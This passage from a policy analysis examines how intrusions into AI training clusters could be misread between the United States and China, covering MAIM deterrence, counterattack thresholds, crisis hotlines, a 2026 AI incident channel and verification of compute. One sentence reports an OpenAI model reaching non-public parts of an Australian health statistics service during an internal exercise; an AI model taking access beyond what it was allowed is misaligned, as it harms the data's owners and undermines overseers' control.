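Spying and covert sabotage, the bottom two steps of this ladder, need much the same access. When a company finds an implant, officials who have read the proposal could reasonably ask whether the intruder is only spying or is about to begin sabotage.

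Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim can't tell who did it. That may be true, but the threat of anonymous sabotage gives owners a reason to suspect it whenever training goes wrong. Faulty hardware interrupts large runs so often that a company looking for sabotage would have something to investigate every day.

MAIM involves deliberate threats, so it is closer to deterrence than to a security dilemma, like the American code in Russia's power grid. It could still create a security dilemma as a side effect if officials who expect sabotage mistake ordinary spying for it.

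The weight this deserves depends on who believes in MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney noted in 2025 that it was not widely understood and that nations did not operate under it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that it could work only if the key people already believed in it, and that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". For a misreading, though, the target's officials only have to suspect that the other side believes in MAIM, even if nobody on that side has heard of it.

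### The quarrel over MAIM

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that critics often treat as one. The first is a prediction that rivals will use threats or sabotage to stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly together under that continuing threat. Only the prediction bears on how a government would interpret an implant, though the arguments against the recommendation help in judging how dangerous a misreading would be.

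The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the best-known criticism. They doubt that the threat is credible, because there would be hundreds of AI-related targets and neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that it would deter anyone, because a state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project a rival had wrecked, so it might as well keep trying to finish first.

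They worry most about misperception, and fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". There is no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes too dangerous to tolerate, so each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar view by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace. AI research has no equally clear event, much of it may be invisible, and an attack that used AI could be hard to trace. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short.

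Arnold thinks the espionage itself is destabilizing. If each side expects the winner to dominate, each will hide its work and hunt for spies. Each may also spread false information to look less advanced and avoid sabotage. The other side must then either wait for better information or attack based on what it knows. It could attack a harmless project, perhaps a cloud service for ordinary businesses, or miss a real breakthrough.

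Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. States would spy and prepare sabotage anyway, so it is better for them to discuss what would provoke them. They also think a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how bad it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

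The grid is a poor example for their purpose. Deterrence may explain why nobody has cut the power, but it did not stop Volt Typhoon's hackers from having access to American energy companies for years. If a similar threat protected training clusters, rivals might not sabotage them but still plant implants in them. Each time an implant was discovered, Buchanan's problem would arise again.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right on the main point, though. They accept that poor visibility and the chance of a sudden breakthrough could plausibly drive states to escalate early or by mistake, which supports the case that the argument has more force for AI training clusters. The RAND critics fear the same thing. The two camps disagree about whether open threats would make such escalation more or less likely, and there is very little evidence on either side. *Against racing to AGI*, which sides with the critics,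 finds that the risk of escalation rises under a deterrence regime but also under an unrestrained race.

### How long could a government wait?

A government that finds hackers in a port can usually investigate for months, as American agencies did with Volt Typhoon. It could do the same if it found them in a training cluster, unless the delay might make it lose a lead it could never regain.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) think that a lead of only several months could become a massive strategic advantage and lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. They wrote as staff and a guest scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, so people close to defence planning take the idea seriously. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether a state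 might go to war to secure the benefits of advanced AI for itself or deny them to a rival. An implant in a training cluster could help with the first aim by copying the model, or with the second by damaging it.

The most serious version of the fear involves nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Fearon contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection in which experts disagree about how much advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance.

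Nobody knows how fast a lead could grow. Abecassis suggested that an intelligence recursion might take days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and many advances to need years of testing and manufacturing before they have any effect. If so, a rival would face no single moment when it had to act.

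These are all forecasts. AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and Rendall and colleagues regard this as arguably the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. But that is far from showing that a few months' lead would be decisive.

A government could still act on a mistaken forecast, as European leaders did in 1914. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

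### Reasons for calm

Sabotaging a training run kills nobody. The owner can restart from a checkpoint, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can move training to another site and rebuild a destroyed data centre. A president who wanted to retaliate with force would have to explain to the public and allies why a few weeks of lost computing justified it. At present most people regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable.

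The lack of casualties could make sabotage more likely, since a leader who would never order an attack on a hospital's electricity might approve one on a training cluster. Generous and colleagues worry that wars between autonomous machines could lower the threshold for fighting because fewer people would die, and the same could be true of sabotage against AI. But the lack of casualties also makes it easier for the victim to let the matter drop.

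The victim would usually be a company. It would lose money and time, but its country could still defend itself, whereas an implant in a missile command network could put that ability in doubt. This difference is a strong reason for calm as long as the armed forces do not depend heavily on the model in training. The company may also prefer to handle the intrusion quietly.

That condition may not last. Generous and colleagues want American weapons laboratories to work much more closely with AI companies, and ask whether those companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if their models were used in a war. Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms already have close ties to the government and must assist it on request. Beijing could therefore treat an American hack of a Chinese AI company as an intrusion against the state, while Washington still treated a Chinese hack of an American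 one as a crime against a business.

### Spying as reassurance

Espionage could also make the race less frightening. If each side can see roughly what the other has, neither has to assume the worst. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite argue that spies would steal any breakthrough so quickly that no lead could last. If they are right, rivals would have no reason to fear the leader, even though the theft alarms the leader itself.

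The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent during the Cold War by tacitly tolerating a good deal of each other's spying. Arnold accepts that this helped support nuclear deterrence, but adds that a few botched spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation. Arnold considers it an open question whether either side would accept the other's spies for the sake of stability in AI.

Good intelligence is one of four parts of Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, along with promises not to attack, continued investment in AI and a society better able to withstand harm from it. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that no first strike could cripple it. American officials would then know more about Chinese AI while Chinese officials knew less about American AI, which might reassure Washington but would probably frighten Beijing.

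Reassurance from a secret implant also ends when the cluster's owner finds the implant. Suppose Chinese officials have watched an American cluster for two years and stayed calm because they could see that its models were improving slowly. The company then finds and removes the implant. The Americans are alarmed because somebody was inside, and the Chinese are alarmed because they can no longer see in. Chinese officials may even wonder whether the company searched so hard because it had something new to hide.

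Spies also have to find something reassuring. If an implant revealed that recursive self-improvement was under way, the discovery would cause the crisis that spying was supposed to prevent. On balance, espionage probably calms rivals while progress is gradual and both sides have roughly equal access. It would help least if one side pulled ahead quickly.

### An implant found on day 50

An imagined case shows how much depends on the disputed forecasts. An American company is on day 50 of a 100-day training run when an engineer finds an implant in the firmware of the controllers that manage its servers. The implant can read and change passing data, and it has sent out a few small files. Investigators link it to China and find no sign that it has altered anything.

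Advisers would tell the company to pause the run and replace the firmware whether or not they accept Buchanan's argument, because this would stop both theft and sabotage. The hard question is whether the American government should also disable China's leading training cluster, in case the engineers have missed other implants and China is about to sabotage the run and pull ahead.

Under the threshold rule, the government should attack if the chance that the implant is for sabotage exceeds C / (C + L). C is the harm from attacking a rival that was only spying, and L is the loss if the government doesn't attack and the sabotage happens. The figures below are invented.

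| | Case for alarm | Case for calm | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the implant is for sabotage | 40% | 10% | Partly evidence, such as earlier thefts of AI secrets and what the implant has done so far |
| L, the loss from sabotage | 20 times C | One-twentieth of C | Mostly forecasts of whether a lead would be decisive |
| Threshold for a counterattack | About 5% | About 95% | The rule |
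| Decision | Attack | Hold back | |

The two camps reach different decisions because they expect losses of different sizes, so swapping their estimates of the implant's purpose would change neither decision. A government that thinks a decisive lead is at stake would attack even if it saw only a 10 percent chance that the implant was offensive, while one that expects to lose a few weeks of training would hold back even at 40 percent.

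The rule can also be written in terms of odds. The government should attack when

p / (1 − p) > C / L,

where p is the chance of sabotage. Moving from 10 to 40 percent makes the odds six times as high. The two estimates of L differ by a factor of 400, so better forensic work could not settle a disagreement that large.

Most governments would be less sure of the future than either camp, so evidence about the intruder would matter much more to them. Suppose the loss is 20 times C if a lead proves decisive and one-twentieth of C if it does not. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of sabotage should then attack only if it thinks a decisive lead is at least 45 percent likely. If it sees a 40 percent chance of sabotage, that threshold falls to about 7 percent. In such a case, proof that the implant could only copy files might prevent a war.

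The rule favors the counterattack in two ways. First, it counts the harm of attacking only when the alarm is false, although a war would be terrible even if China had been preparing sabotage. Counting that harm in both cases barely changes the alarmed government's 5 percent threshold, but with the calm camp's figures, even certainty that China was preparing sabotage would not justify an attack. Second, the rule assumes that the counterattack would work. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined rival for long. If the attack had only a one in five chance of preventing the loss, the alarmed government's threshold under the original rule would rise from about 5 to 20 percent, and it should hold back unless it had some evidence of sabotage.

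The government could also wait while investigators examine the implant. A two-week delay would do little harm if an AI lead takes months to become decisive, but a great deal if it takes days. The Americans would have some evidence of their own on this, because the company's engineers know how much their models are speeding up their research. If the leading American company is nowhere near a recursion, a Chinese rival some months behind it probably isn't either.

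## What could make an intrusion less alarming

A government that has prepared will have more choices if it finds an implant in its best training cluster. Better defences are the most dependable preparation, because a state can build them without a rival's help. Hotlines and promises have mostly worked poorly when relations were at their worst. Agreed inspections could remove one of the main reasons to break into clusters, but most of the tools for checking what a cluster is running are still research proposals.

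Buchanan thinks states can ease a security dilemma even if they cannot escape it. According to Slayton's review in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan's book recommends better basic defences, more trust between pairs of the most capable states, and costly signals of good intentions.

### Better basic defences

Basic defences include prompt software updates, log-ins that need more than a password, and networks divided so that one stolen account does not give access to everything. These defences weaken Buchanan's argument at two points. A state that can keep hackers out has less to gain from breaking into the hackers' computers, and leaders who trust their networks are less likely to believe that attackers nearly always win.

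The recommendation to improve defences surprised Slayton, who thought the effort would fail if cyberspace really favoured offence. Buchanan denies claiming that it does. Better defences will calm leaders only if they notice the improvement. Defenders' successes are mostly invisible, while spectacular break-ins make headlines, so leaders could keep believing that attackers had the advantage long after it had shrunk.

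Basic defences also keep out amateurs like the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise, which leaves investigators with fewer harmless intruders to mistake for a hostile state. But the intruders who still get in will be more skilled on average, so finding one may be more alarming.

A training cluster should be easier to protect than a power grid. It occupies a few sites, its equipment is fairly new, and its owner is usually rich. The owner can keep the management system off the internet, check firmware before installing it and store checkpoints offline.

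Offline checkpoints also make it safer to wait, because they reduce the loss from sabotage. If checkpoints and spare machines cut that loss from 20 times the harm of a false alarm to 3 times, the probability of sabotage needed to justify a counterattack rises from about 5 percent to 25 percent. Neither helps if the intruder came to copy the model.

### Trust between leading states

A state will be less alarmed by an implant if it believes its rival means no harm. The Internet Governance Project doubts that diplomacy can produce enough trust. It models the cybersecurity dilemma as a game in which each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack, although both would be better off if neither did. Trust does not change those incentives, and governments often break agreements when conditions change. The project would rather change the incentives by using independent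 attribution to increase the consequences of attacking, and by making defence cheaper.

That game describes a state that profits from hacking, such as one that steals industrial designs. Two states that want only safety are in a different position, which Jervis compared to a stag hunt. The hunters get the best meal by working together, but each will leave to catch a rabbit if he expects the others to do the same. The payoffs below are invented but follow that pattern.

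| A state's payoff | Its rival stays out | Its rival breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| The state stays out | 3 | 0 |
| The state breaks in | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the rival stays out. Staying out is worth 3q on average, and breaking in is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The state should therefore stay out when

3q > 1 + q, which means q > 1/2.

The outcome depends on how much a state trusts the other to hold back. It breaks in if it sees a 40 percent chance that the other will show restraint, but stays out if it sees a 60 percent chance. Better defences reduce the trust needed. If they raise the payoff from 0 to 0.5 for a state that holds back alone, it will stay out once it puts the chance of the other's restraint above one-third.

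An AI cluster is probably closer to the Internet Governance Project's game, because a stolen model is valuable to a rival even if its owner is peaceful. Trust might keep China from sabotaging an American training run, but it would be much less likely to keep China from copying the model.

Buchanan's focus on the most capable states also leaves out some dangerous pairs. In the 2017 interview with Defense One, he worried that the dilemma could arise between India and Pakistan in a way nobody had anticipated.

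### Why a signal has to cost something

A state that is planning an attack will promise peace as readily as one that is not. A signal is informative only if a peaceful state can afford it and an aggressive one cannot. Let G be what a state gains when its rival believes it is peaceful. If the signal costs a peaceful state P and an aggressive state A, only the peaceful state will send it when

P < G < A.

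A verbal promise costs both of them almost nothing, so both will make it.

Buchanan suggests disclosing zero-day flaws. Once the software's maker repairs one, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including the rival. A state that had planned an attack through the flaw loses much more by disclosing it than a state that mainly wants to protect its own networks, since the repair protects those networks too.

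The American record on disclosing software flaws is hard for a rival to interpret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. It kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. The NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw leaked in 2017, and the makers of WannaCry then used the tool to spread WannaCry around the world.

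Chinese officials can see which flaws the NSA discloses but not which ones it keeps. A state that discloses 20 flaws may have 20 left or 200, and one flaw in the right industrial controller may be more useful to an attacker than a hundred in office software. AI makes disclosure an even weaker signal of a state's intentions. If a model can quickly find a replacement for each disclosed flaw, an aggressive state can disclose many of them without losing much of its ability to attack. Disclosure would still be good for defence.

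Buchanan's other example is support for stronger encryption, which would make an intelligence agency lose access to traffic it can now read. This signal requires a larger sacrifice, but it could also encourage intrusions, because agencies that can no longer read messages in transit have more reason to break into the computers at either end.

The United States could disclose flaws in the firmware that manages servers in AI clusters. Chinese clusters with the same equipment would become safer, and American hackers would give up a way in. But China could not rule out that they had another.

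### Hotlines and the promise not to steal

Hotlines give alarmed officials a way to ask questions before they act. They address the last step of Buchanan's argument, in which fear leads to escalation. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a direct telephone line between senior officials for crises in cyberspace. They also arranged to send urgent questions about hacking through centres they had built to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

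The Obama administration reportedly used the second route on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against further interference in the American election. By then Russia had stolen and released the emails. Russia is not known to have tampered with the vote count the following week, but the warning may have had nothing to do with that.

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither the United States nor China would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. If both had kept the promise, investigators who found an intrusion would have had one fewer motive to consider. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after the United States indicted Chinese military hackers. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking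 the promise.

Even if China kept the promise, it would not protect an AI cluster. Both governments remained free to spy for national security, and because a leading AI model has military as well as commercial uses, a thief could always claim national security as the reason for stealing it.

China and the United States have also had crisis lines since 1998. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) finds that Beijing rarely uses them in a crisis. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although the Americans thought both sides had set up the line for such events. The two countries set up a line for cybercrime and related issues in 2016.

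Freeman and McFarland give three reasons for China's reluctance to use crisis lines. Its leaders suspect that the lines encourage American risk-taking, much as seatbelts might encourage speeding. Its strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick conversation could take away. And officials below the top leadership cannot safely talk to a foreign government until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

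Reassurance has worked at least once. In the autumn of 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reassured his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. Freeman and McFarland note that China seemed to welcome the call because it thought an American attack might be imminent. This is encouraging for Buchanan's worst case, since officials who have found an implant and fear an attack would be in a similar position. Unofficial contacts also helped by conveying Chinese worries to the Pentagon.

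A text line might work better than a telephone. Freeman and McFarland cite the risk expert Christian Ruhl, who proposes a text line that lets an official acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer in Beijing could then confirm that somebody had read an American warning while the leaders decided what to say.

### The AI incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the system later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They also agreed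 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

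On the eve of the summit, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack.

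The summit does not appear to have filled these gaps. Afterwards, Bessent emphasized a different result, the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work.

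Bessent says a government would use the channel to report a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes mentions an incident that would have qualified if it had happened in China. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, an American warning would be more convincing before China found the agent than after, because it would admit to something China might never have noticed.

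The channel is much less useful for explaining an implant, because only the government that planted it knows its purpose. China could deny planting it or say it was only for spying, but it would give the same answers if it were preparing sabotage. The United States could still use the channel to tell China that it had isolated the cluster and was not about to retaliate. That might keep China from misreading the American response, even if it didn't help the United States work out what the implant was for.

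A dedicated channel has some advantages over the old ones. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that the existing lines lack people who can judge an AI incident, and that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. An AI agent could do a lot before that call takes place.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information, set rules for notification and review incidents. They model it on a 1998 agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea, and argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. That agreement lasted, but it did not prevent the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, and the American ambassador's call still went unanswered for the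 first 12 hours. Regular meetings would probably help most before a crisis, by teaching each side what the other considers normal.

### Putting targets off limits

States could also agree not to hack some networks. Researchers often suggest nuclear command systems, where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. If most states obeyed the ban, an intrusion into a protected network could no longer pass as ordinary spying, so intruders' purposes would be easier to distinguish.

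Governments have made some promises of this kind. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed on a voluntary norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure. In 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that Russia should not attack. The sectors cover much of the American economy, including food, banking and information technology.

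A ban on damage is fairly easy to check, since the victim will usually notice a blackout. But it would still allow the intrusions that frighten the target in Buchanan's argument. The Volt Typhoon hackers, for example, could keep access to American power companies for years without damaging anything.

A ban on entry would cover prepositioning, and it would also prevent accidents. Buchanan told Defense One about an internet outage in Syria in 2012 that, according to Edward Snowden, American spies had caused by mistake. However, a ban on entry is very hard to verify. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has hidden an implant in a protected network, and its search would find such an implant 30 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to

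(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41 percent.

The rival can't easily prove its innocence either, because it would have to open its own hacking operations to inspection to show that it has no access. The ban might reduce the number of intrusions, but it would make each one more alarming, because a government that found an implant would also learn that the other side had broken their mutual promise to stay out.

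A complete ban on entering AI clusters seems unlikely to last. Rivals want to know what is happening in them, supporters of MAIM want the option of sabotage, and the Pentagon's policy of defending forward depends on entering foreign networks. A narrower promise to stay out of the power and cooling controls might have a better chance, because spies have less to gain there. An implant in the cooling system would then be stronger evidence of planned sabotage than it is now.

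### What an inspector would need to see

Rivals would have less need to spy on each other if they agreed to monitoring that openly gave them some of the same information. No agreement between the United States and China provides for inspections of AI clusters, so the evidence comes from research on possible treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that researchers often use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The agency combines records of nuclear material with site visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

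An inspector would need to know where the large clusters are, how many chips they contain and what the chips have been doing. Under one approach, described in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), states agree on an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and inspectors check everything above it. The amount used in training is roughly

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

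An inspector who can count the chips and confirm how long they ran one job can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would take about 29 days to do 10^26 operations.

Checking the size of a training run is not enough, because a better method can produce a stronger model from the same computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) rates reviews that look for new training methods as especially valuable. But a breakthrough that would alarm a rival is usually also a trade secret, so new methods are among the things the host most wants to hide, along with the model's weights, customer data and the layout of its security.

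| Tool | What an inspector could learn | State of the tool in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared sites | How many chips are there, and of what kind | Usable now, but labour-intensive and not continuous |
| A record of traffic on the cluster's outside link | Whether declared work matches the data that went in and out | Research proposal |
| Protected areas inside chips | Which programs a chip ran | Basic versions are on sale, but both sides must trust the chip |
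| Tamper-proof enclosures around chips | Whether anybody has interfered with the hardware | Research proposal |
| Searches for heat, sound or visible traces | Whether there are undeclared sites | Uncertain |

The traffic record is meant to reconcile the two sides' needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the processors inside. The inspector can hold a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from a much longer piece of data, while the host keeps the data. If the host later reveals part of the data for a check, the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered it.

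The most demanding audits, with surprise visits, dismantled hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Secret data centres are a bigger problem, and the most difficult one according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A state could declare its biggest clusters and test new ideas in a hidden one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide one in the sea. This was unclear because nobody had seriously investigated how easy it would be to detect.

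Partial observation might even make matters worse. Slayton reports that Buchanan considers rivals most dangerous to each other when they know something about each other's capabilities but remain substantially uncertain. If inspectors found that a declared cluster had stood half idle for a month, their government might be reassured, or it might conclude that the real work was going on elsewhere.

### Inspectors as spies

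Inspection gives a rival some of the access that an implant would. A visitor who learns how the cooling works and where the checkpoints are can tell a saboteur what to attack. A monitoring device on a cluster's external link is well placed for spying, and a faulty or malicious one could interrupt the cluster's traffic. China has already objected to the idea of tracking devices in American chips, so it would probably not welcome American monitors in its data centres.

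In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover among the United Nations inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq. This gives host countries good reason to ask what else an inspector's equipment can do.

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so it's possible that no government would admit a tool that works in the paper's analysis.

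Hosts could limit the danger by supplying the monitoring equipment themselves, though the inspectors would then worry that it hid violations. Alternatively, the inspectors could bring ten identical devices and let the host choose nine to take apart and install the tenth. If the inspectors have tampered with one, it has only a 10 percent chance of ending up in the cluster. This works only if the host's engineers can recognise a hidden function, so the devices would have to be far simpler than the chips they monitor.
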